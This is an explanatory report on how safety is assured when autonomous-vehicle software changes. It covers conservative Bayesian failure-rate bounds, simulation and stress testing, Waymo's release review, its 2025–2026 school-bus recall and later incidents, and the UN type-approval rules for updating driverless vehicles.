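In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, then adjusts these probabilities as results come in. Few assessors can justify so many numbers. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only one or two statements that they can defend, such as "there is an 80 per cent chance that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Many sets of probabilities fit such a statement, so the assessor finds the set that gives the worst result after testing and claims no more than that result supports.

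Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new system that people believe to be better than the old one. In their simplest case, the assessor knows the old failure rate, p, and has confidence c that the new rate is no worse. Before the new system has run at all, the worst possibility is that it matches the old rate if the belief is right and fails every time if the belief is wrong. Its expected failure rate is then at most

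c p + (1 − c)

With c at 90 per cent and a very small p, this is about one failure every ten miles. No robotaxi is that bad, and a short drive would prove it. Littlewood and colleagues also review an earlier result that takes testing into account. If we treat each mile as a test, the expected failure rate after n failure-free miles is at most

[c p (1 − p)^n + (1 − c) z (1 − z)^n] / [c (1 − p)^n + (1 − c) (1 − z)^n]

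Here z is the new system's failure rate if it is worse than the old one, and the assessor picks the z that makes the whole expression largest. That value is slightly more than one failure in n miles, because a system with a very high failure rate would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one with a very low rate would do little harm.

We can use Waymo's rate of serious crashes, about 0.011 per million miles, as the old rate. The table gives the highest expected rate for a new release that has had no serious crash. A tenth of the fleet would drive the first distance in a week. The second distance is the total over four weeks.

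| Confidence that the release is no worse | Serious crashes per million miles, after 400,000 miles | After 16 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.028 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.014 |
| 99% | 0.020 | 0.011 |

The human benchmark is 0.21. With 90 per cent confidence in the update, one week on a tenth of the fleet is enough to bring the expected rate down to about half the human rate. With 50 per cent confidence, the expected rate after the same week is still more than three times the human rate. The distance driven in that week is not directly comparable with the 14.3 million miles calculated earlier, because that figure was based on 95 per cent confidence, which is a stronger claim than an expected rate. But the example shows that early in a release, most of the assurance comes from the belief that the update did no harm.

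The example also treats the old rate as known, but that rate comes from only three crashes, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Littlewood and colleagues cover cases where the assessor is unsure of the old rate, but the formulas are more complicated.

They also warn against reusing the old version's probabilities as the starting point for the new one, which can look cautious if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version had a 90 per cent chance of causing 0.01 serious crashes per million miles and a 10 per cent chance of causing 1. If the new version had the same two possible rates, 16 million miles without a serious crash would practically rule out the higher one, leaving an expected rate of 0.010.

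But suppose the developers' changes would have cut the higher rate from 1 to 0.06. The new version is certainly no worse than the old one, yet its expected rate after the same test is 0.012. A car with a rate of 0.06 has a fair chance of completing 16 million miles without a serious crash, so the test can't rule it out. The shortcut is too optimistic because it leaves out bad versions that can still pass the test.

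### Where the confidence comes from

This method depends on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines several ways to justify that confidence. If developers have only removed known faults, it depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse. If they have added an independent monitor that can trigger a safe action, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed, which justifies very high confidence.

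Neither argument fits a retrained network well, since retraining to improve one behaviour can make others worse. A developer could instead look at past releases. If 6 of the last 60 were worse than their predecessors, it might be reasonable to have 90 per cent confidence that the next one won't be. But the developer would have to know which releases were worse, and four weeks of driving can fail to reveal even a tenfold increase in serious crashes.

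A vehicle's design can also provide confidence before any road testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) find in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that prior knowledge helps substantially when the design supports strong expectations of safety. A car with a proved plan checker, like the Munich BMW, would be a good candidate for this approach if its perception software had not changed.

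Old miles can lose relevance even when the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through a winter and continues into summer. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because it has fewer scenarios with rain, darkness or other adverse conditions. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it can't show whether summer is more dangerous. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

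A developer can also limit how much it needs to prove at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for new aircraft types. To certify a type, an authority needs enough confidence for only the first six months of service with a small number of aircraft. Six months without a failure then help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites work by Bishop and colleagues that turns this idea into a method for autonomous vehicles. The paper also stresses that the records need enough detail. If a log doesn't separate a safety monitor's false alarms from its missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

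### Replayed and simulated driving

Simulation lets developers test a release in rare situations before it carries passengers. The simplest method is to replay recorded drives with the new software in control. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same drive and look for differences, much as they would compare two detectors on the same images.

Recorded road users can't react to the new software, a problem that also applies to the traffic scenes Pek replayed. If the new version brakes a second earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Developers therefore have to model how other people would have responded. Salako and Muhammad point out a related problem with safety monitors. If a car brakes and nothing bad happens, this doesn't show that it needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have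 happened if it hadn't braked, and the answer depends on the model used.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with the company's software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure on the road. However, all of these crashes involved human drivers, so the simulations can't cover deaths that only an automated car would cause.

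Adaptive stress testing searches for new failures instead of replaying old ones. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. To test a car, a learning program controls the car's surroundings in a simulator, choosing, for example, when a pedestrian steps out or how large a sensor error is. The program is rewarded for causing a collision and penalized for each unlikely choice, so it learns to produce the most plausible failures. These failures give developers specific problems to fix, but they don't provide a crash rate, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the car is safe.

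Testers can make dangers more common in a simulator and still estimate the real crash rate, as long as they record how much more common they made each one. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose that one driver in 100,000 cuts in dangerously, and that the car crashes in one out of 20 such cases. In ordinary traffic, the car would crash once in every 2 million encounters. If a simulator made one driver in ten cut in dangerously, the car would crash once in every 200 encounters. Dangerous drivers would be 10,000 times too common, so the tester would count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate would still be one in 2 million, but it would take far less driving to produce.

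A crash in real traffic can depend on what several vehicles do over many seconds, so it is hard to choose which manoeuvres to make more common. Reinforcement learning could find them, but the program learns nothing about crashes from the uneventful moments that make up almost all driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and connected the critical ones, so that the program learned only from situations in which a crash was possible.

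Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles that had learned when to make a dangerous move. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. At those rates, 275 million miles of ordinary driving would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 test miles.

Even with the speed-up, the test needs good traffic data. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common on the road as in the data, the estimated rate of such crashes will be ten times too low. As with SMIRK's simulated scenes, the test also can't reveal a danger that nobody put into the traffic.

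### When to trust a simulator

Bloomfield and colleagues' tests of a self-driving golf cart showed how much a simulator can miss. They ran the cart in a virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory, with a picture of a car on a panel in front of it. The cart's detector often classified the whole panel as a bed. After one brake command, the cart could not speed up until it stopped completely. Its laser sensor also failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot.

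None of these faults had appeared in the virtual tests. The blank space around the picture probably caused the first one, so it is more relevant to the laboratory setup than to driving on a road. The other two involved behavior of the cart's equipment that the virtual tests had not reproduced.

The simulator used for the virtual tests also could not keep up with real time, and its timing varied from run to run, so the same test could give different results. This weakness matters more for software updates because when a test result changes after an update, the cause may be the simulator instead of the new software.

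A developer can check a simulator by reproducing recorded drives and repeating each test to see how much the results vary. A stricter check is to predict how often the next release will brake hard or have a near miss, then compare the prediction with what happens on the road. This works best for common events. If a simulator predicts 11 injury crashes for a release and 11 occur, the release's true average could still be between 5.5 and 19.7.

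*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, recommends checking whether a simulation is fit for its purpose before relying on its results. The UN rules for driverless vehicles, discussed later, legally require this check.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo combines these kinds of evidence in a readiness review. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company carries out this review before safety-relevant software updates, as well as before it moves into new areas or introduces a new vehicle. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out its twelve criteria. Several concern the car's design, cybersecurity and the handling of known faults. These five deal most directly with how a new release drives:

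| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Whether the software handles other people's mistakes as well as a reference driver, such as a model of an alert, unimpaired human |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | How often and for how long cars stop, slow down or get stranded |
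| Rules of the road | Scores in sets of test scenarios, and rates of violations on the road or in simulation |
| High-severity risk | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones come to light |

To predict collision risk, Waymo's analysts combine real crashes and near misses with simulations of what could have happened. They use tests of the new release and data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant". Judging that relevance plays the same role as the assessor's confidence does in the conservative Bayesian method. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that different data sources justify different degrees of confidence, but they don't give a formula for weighting miles driven by earlier releases.

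The reviewers can approve a release with restrictions, such as keeping it out of dense fog, introducing it gradually, capping the fleet's mileage or allowing more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap limits the harm if the evidence is wrong. If the highest expected rate is 0.11 serious crashes per million miles, as in the 90 per cent example, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes to 0.11. During the rollout, Waymo's staff compare the cars' performance with the predictions used to approve the release, and can suspend the service.

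The specialist responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior managers, which recommends a decision to Waymo's Safety Board. No criterion formally has priority over the others, and Waymo seldom judges a release unacceptable because of one failed measure. But Favarò and colleagues note that single events have blocked entire deployments.

Favarò and colleagues say that the people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and that another internal reviewer checks for bias. However, every decision-maker the paper describes is inside the company. The paper also leaves out the numerical targets because, they argue, industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. An outside reader can therefore see what Waymo examines before a release, but not how large a regression it would accept.

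## Waymo's school bus recall and the fix that did not settle it

After Waymo released new software in August 2025, some of its cars no longer stayed stopped for a school bus until its red lights stopped flashing. Crash totals are slow to reveal this kind of fault because cars rarely need the lost behaviour. Waymo updated every car by 17 November and then issued a recall, but its cars kept passing buses that had their red lights flashing. A year later, the US road safety regulator was still trying to determine whether the repair had worked.

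That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had not approved the software beforehand, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and press for a recall. For Waymo, a recall means a formal safety filing and a change to cars it already owns.

### A release that changed one prediction

Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it submitted that December. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The 20 August release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

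By this account, existing features moved the car, and only the predictions they received were new. Engineers who tested either part alone could easily miss such a fault. A new prediction method can be more accurate overall and still trigger the wrong response in one situation.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car emerged from a side street beside a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

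Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour that month while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company committee approved a fix for release outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The fix gave staying stopped for a bus with active signals priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The update also improved behaviour around school buses in other ways, which the filing does not list.

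### Violations before and after the update

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing vehicles. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Waymo's filing links 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September onwards. The remaining violations may have occurred before the August release was widespread or had another cause.

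The school district, Austin ISD, complained to Waymo on 20 November that five of the 19 incidents had happened after the company assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so the cars in those five incidents may have been running the old software, and the incidents don't show that the update failed.

That explanation doesn't account for later incidents. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Five of them therefore came after the date when Waymo says it had updated every car.

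These numbers are too small to show whether the update helped. Excluding holidays, there were a little over five school weeks between 17 November and mid-January. At the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about eight in that time. Even if the update had changed nothing, there would have been a 19 per cent chance of five or fewer.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November, on NHTSA's behalf, whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 cars and required no new software, since Waymo counted the November update as the remedy. The company reported no collisions. In *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving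 Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, Shepardson (2025) quotes Waymo as saying the update had "meaningfully improved performance".

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, is examining the Austin incidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather.

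The bus had stopped to pick up children on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car following it did the same.

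The Waymo car initially complied with a law that four human drivers broke, but violated it after a worker answered its request for help incorrectly. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain the worker's error. The video may have been unclear, or the other cars passing the bus may have made the signals seem inactive.

The design let one wrong answer from a worker start the car moving. If the worker wrongly says that the bus's signals are off, the car may drive towards a child, whereas the opposite mistake only makes the car wait a little longer. Waymo could require a second person to confirm that the signals are off, or keep the car still whenever its own cameras detect flashing red lights.

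### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

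A recall query may lead to a new or wider recall, or to no further action, and does not itself establish that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the document opening the query refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but keeps the total confidential. Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January, and 19 of them came before the update was complete. NHTSA must therefore know of many later incidents missing from Austin's count, or have left out some of the earlier ones.

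Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This can be true even if NHTSA is right, because the later incidents may all have happened between November and March. Not every violation leads to a citation either, and the first event in Waymo's recall filing did not. Even if the violations stopped in March, a later change may have stopped them, in which case the November update was still inadequate.

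### Regression, incomplete repair or a joint failure

In its filing, Waymo describes a regression in which a change to the prediction method caused cars to lose a behaviour they previously had. Its engineers noticed a rise in incidents, which supports this account. But Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, asks whether cars had been passing buses all along without Waymo noticing or acting. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported nine incidents in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of the nine came before the August release, the new prediction method cannot explain them all.

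The repair may also have been incomplete. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. Waymo's explanation covers only cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off, not cars that never reacted to the bus. A car that failed to detect the stop arm would also drive past without reacting, and changing its priorities would not correct that. Koopman also speculates that Waymo had switched to end-to-end machine learning. The filing describes separate features for predicting other vehicles' behaviour and avoiding blocking them, which doesn't sound like a single learned model, but the description doesn't establish how much of the system is learned.

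In the incident on 12 January, the fault lay in the car and the remote worker together. The car may have been right to stop and send the worker a question, and the worker may have made an ordinary mistake, but the car still passed the bus. Correcting the prediction method would not prevent this. Even a low error rate among workers would matter if cars sent them questions often. Waymo has not published the real figures, but if, hypothetically, cars sent questions about 150 buses a week and workers wrongly answered "No" 1% of the time, the fleet would illegally pass one or two buses every week.

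The same records and tests could distinguish between these explanations:

| Explanation | Pattern in the incident records | Result of replaying recorded encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Violations per bus encounter rise with the August release | The release before August waits where the August release drives on |
| Incomplete repair | After 17 November, cars pass buses without asking anyone | The November release still drives on in some encounters |
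| Human and machine together | Cars stop, ask, and move after a wrong answer | The car waits when testers replace the wrong answer with the right one |

The public evidence that a regression caused at least some of the autumn incidents is fairly strong, since Waymo admits it and identified the change responsible. The later incidents need a further explanation. The NTSB has documented a joint failure in one of them, but nobody outside Waymo and the agencies can tell how many of the others followed the same pattern.

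### Restricting where the cars drive

Without waiting for a diagnosis, Austin ISD demanded in November that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman argues that Waymo should have taken stopped school buses out of its operational design domain (ODD). He suggests avoiding published bus stops at pick-up times, or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off.

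In 2026, Waymo did restrict its ODD when other faults appeared:

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Immediate restriction | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | None | 5–17 November 2025 |
| 26E026 | Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Weather limits and changes to maps | In development when Waymo filed in May 2026 |
| 26E035 | Entering freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving | Installed from 16 June 2026 |

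The flood recall began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at a lower speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted its cars the same day, keeping them away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. Waymo could apply this interim remedy without knowing how to make a car handle deep water, but the remedy depended on weather information and maps good enough to keep the cars away from floods.

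According to NHTSA's report on the freeway recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, and the company limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, after those limits ended, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo imposed limits again, started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

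In the autumn, Waymo cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that eight did so between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three more followed on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo's new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the interim remedy is again to keep them off freeways. More than three months passed between the June software update and the first incident in the new filing. The update may have had some effect, but it didn't solve the problem.

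School buses are harder to exclude from a service area than freeways, because buses move and may run late. Closing the service during the hours the district chose would have avoided most encounters, but it would also have removed more than eight hours of service each school day. Some passengers would presumably have travelled with human drivers instead, who also pass stopped school buses. Waymo defended staying on the road by pointing out that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do.

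Koopman replies that a good driving record doesn't excuse anyone from stopping for a school bus, and he estimates that Waymo's cars are about ten times worse at this than human drivers. The district recorded 24 violations for roughly 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 for other cars. But NHTSA's figures imply that each Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, while an ordinary American car drives perhaps 230, so Waymo's violation rate per mile would be closer to three times that of other cars. Neither calculation accounts for how often each group meets a stopped bus.

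Even so, an average crash rate is the wrong measure for deciding whether to keep driving near school buses. The restriction would have applied to one situation, in which Waymo knew its software had a fault and had no public evidence that the fault was fixed. In the flood case, Waymo imposed limits within a day after a single event.

### What would prove the repair

A convincing proof that the repair works would start by reproducing the fault in simulation. Engineers would run the August release on recorded bus encounters and confirm that it passes the buses the real cars passed. They would then run the earlier release and the repaired one on the same recordings. If the August release stops in the simulator for a bus it passed on the road, the simulator has failed to reproduce the fault, and the repaired release's success there would be weak evidence that the repair works.

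Replaying recorded drives is a more reliable test of how software handles a stopped school bus than of how it handles most traffic. The recorded road users can't react to the new software, but a car that correctly waits for the bus gives them little to react to. If the software drives off instead, it has already failed the test, so the other vehicles' responses don't matter.

Known failures are only part of the test, because developers can fix each recorded case and leave similar ones unsolved. Engineers would also vary the lighting, the number of lanes, the direction of approach and how much other traffic hides the stop arm. To cover the 12 January failure, they would have a simulated remote worker give the car wrong answers and check that the car stays still.

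After that, the repaired release has to encounter real buses on the road. According to Blad, Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Suppose 3,000 of these encounters require the car to stop. By the approximation used earlier for miles, if there are no violations in n such encounters, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A week without a violation would therefore put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. A single violation would raise the number of encounters needed to show the same limit by more than half.

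| Claim about the violation rate | Encounters needed with no violations | School weeks | Encounters needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 | 474,000 |

At a rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters, the fleet would still pass a school bus illegally about every three weeks. At 1 in 100,000, it would do so about once a school year, but demonstrating that rate would take almost three school years. If Waymo released new software every four weeks, each version would have only about 12,000 encounters, enough to support a claim of 1 in 4,000. Road evidence can therefore confirm a large improvement quickly, but to demonstrate very low rates, Waymo would also need replay and evidence that later releases had not undone the fix.

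The same method gives a rough estimate of the improvement implied by "no citations since March". Austin's 200 cars were about a fifteenth of the fleet, so they would have had about 200 encounters a week. At that rate, the 19 violations in autumn 2025 would be about one in 130 encounters. From April to early November 2026 there were about 20 school weeks, or 4,000 encounters in Austin. If none of those led to a violation, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,300, at most a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate. This assumes that the bus cameras caught every violation and the district issued a citation for each.

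Encounters are also less varied than their number suggests. A car may meet the same bus at the same stop every morning, so 30,000 encounters could come from a few hundred stops. Somebody also has to find violations without relying on the car, because its records may omit an encounter if its software fails to recognise the school bus. If bus cameras and human reviewers together caught only half of all violations, 30,000 encounters with no recorded violation would support a claimed violation rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

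NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the necessary information in December 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to state how many stopped school buses each car has encountered and which software version was running in each incident. It also asks for video of any remote assistance, Waymo's tests and their results, and every relevant design change since March 2020. With complete responses, NHTSA could calculate a violation rate for each software release and distinguish cars that never stopped from cars that moved after a wrong answer from remote assistance.

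The public may never learn the result. Every answer is blank in the published copy of Waymo's reply to a similar request, made in a separate investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica. Some of those answers may contain trade secrets or personal details. But a table of bus encounters and confirmed violations for each release would reveal little about how the software works, and would let Austin's schools check whether Waymo's cars had improved around their buses.

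## The UN rules for approving driverless vehicles that change

NHTSA could investigate Waymo's August 2025 release only after the cars had begun passing school buses. The European Union, Japan and many other markets instead use type approval, in which an authority decides before sale whether a vehicle type meets the rules. If the manufacturer later changes something the approval covers, it must go back to the authority. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. Authorities must now work out how to apply them to software that may change every few weeks.

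### The same requirements under two treaties

WP.29's members voted on the same requirements twice, once under each of two treaties (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One vote made them UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty with 62 parties. When one party approves a vehicle under this treaty, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The other vote made them Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

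Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations (GTRs) as non-binding templates. Each country decides whether and how to write one into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a party to the 1998 treaty should start that process after WP.29 establishes a GTR, but it can give written notice, with reasons, that it cannot adopt the rules.

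Regulation 185 is due to take effect around 30 January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. With 62 parties, it would take 13 objections to stop it. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after the vote for the rules to take effect, but the secretary of GRVA, the WP.29 working party behind them, told AFP that it would be January 2027.

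The 1998 treaty's executive committee voted to establish GTR 26 in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs is a website that catalogues and summarises WP.29's documents. GTR 26 has no date on which it becomes binding.

| Document | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GTR 26 | Established 24 June 2026 | None until a country writes it into national law |
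| UN Regulation 185 | About 30 January 2027 | Authorities can approve vehicles under it, and other countries that apply it accept their approvals |
| Guidance on both | Possible adoption in March 2027 | Explains the requirements without adding any |

The guidance is likely to arrive after Regulation 185 takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that some governments wanted to finish it sooner, while others thought changing the timetable could jeopardise their national consultations. The first manufacturers to apply may therefore have to work from a draft.

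### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules apply to an ADS that does all the driving within its ODD, including one that sometimes hands control back to a person. They do not cover driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The ADS must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. The rules don't express these requirements as a crash rate or a score. A manufacturer has to support its safety claim in four ways.

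The company needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and acting on them throughout the life of the ADS. The authority audits these procedures. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, auditors check, for instance, that the company's safety policy covers its principles, its organisational structure and how it involves its staff. Such an audit is evidence about the company more than about any particular release. For example, Waymo had a readiness review with twelve criteria, but its August 2025 release still made some cars drive past school buses.

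The company must also show that its tests are credible, whether it ran them in simulation, on a track or on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June 2026 proposal to make manufacturers document what each set of simulation tools covers and what its limits are. This documentation would help an assessor spot gaps like the one Bloomfield and colleagues found with their golf cart, whose virtual tests had not reproduced how its brakes behaved.

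The safety case organizes the evidence into claims and arguments, in much the same form as SMIRK's. The authority reviews it and may run its own tests to confirm parts. The January 2026 draft of the GTR also called for an independent review before the authority's. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, pointed out that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.

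After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder for the ADS, so that investigators can reconstruct what it did.

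### A retrained detector under Regulation 156

Suppose a company has approval under Regulation 185 for a driverless car, finds that the car's detector misses some people on electric scooters, and retrains the detector with new images. Another UN rule, Regulation 156, has governed how manufacturers deliver software updates since 2021.

The company already needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, record and deliver updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, so the company doesn't need a new one for each release.

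The company starts by assessing what the update affects. It has to identify which cars will receive the new detector, confirm that their hardware and other software are compatible with it, and record whether the update alters anything covered by an approval. Even if the update replaces only the network's weights and leaves the code unchanged, the company can't treat it as minor, because new weights can change when the car brakes, waits or swerves.

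Since the detector is part of an approved system, the company notifies the authority that granted the approval. UN vehicle regulations generally provide for three outcomes:

- a revision, in which the authority updates its documents because the change is unlikely to do appreciable harm and the vehicle still complies
- an extension of the approval, often after further checks
- a new approval

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers advanced driver assistance, follows this general structure. It has one section on identifying software and another on modifying a vehicle type and extending its approval.

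For a change to the brakes, the authority could choose between these outcomes by repeating a stopping test, but no equivalent test exists for "competent and careful". The authority has to decide from the company's evidence whether retraining the detector on scooters has made it worse at detecting anything else. To do that, it would need the same image-by-image comparison of old and new versions that SMIRK's developers would need, broken down by type of road user.

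Regulation 156 uses a software identification number, written RXSWIN with the number of the relevant regulation in place of the X. It identifies all the software that matters to approval under that regulation, and an inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. It can keep the old number after a revision, so two cars with the same number may run different detectors. The manufacturer must also keep its own record of every version, and an investigator would need that record to find out which weights a car was using when it hit someone.

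These details may change. In September 2026, GRVA adopted amendments to Regulation 156 on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The company can then install the new detector. It has to protect the update against tampering, make sure the car has enough power to finish the installation, and tell the user what the update changes. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. This protects against a corrupted update, but a correctly installed detector can still perform worse than the one it replaced.

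Monitoring is the last chance to catch that. According to the Alliance, the draft's reporting thresholds included an injury that needs "medical attention" and damage that requires a tow. If the new detector misses a scooter and the rider swerves out of the way, neither threshold is met. The periodic reports could still reveal the problem if the company looks for near misses.

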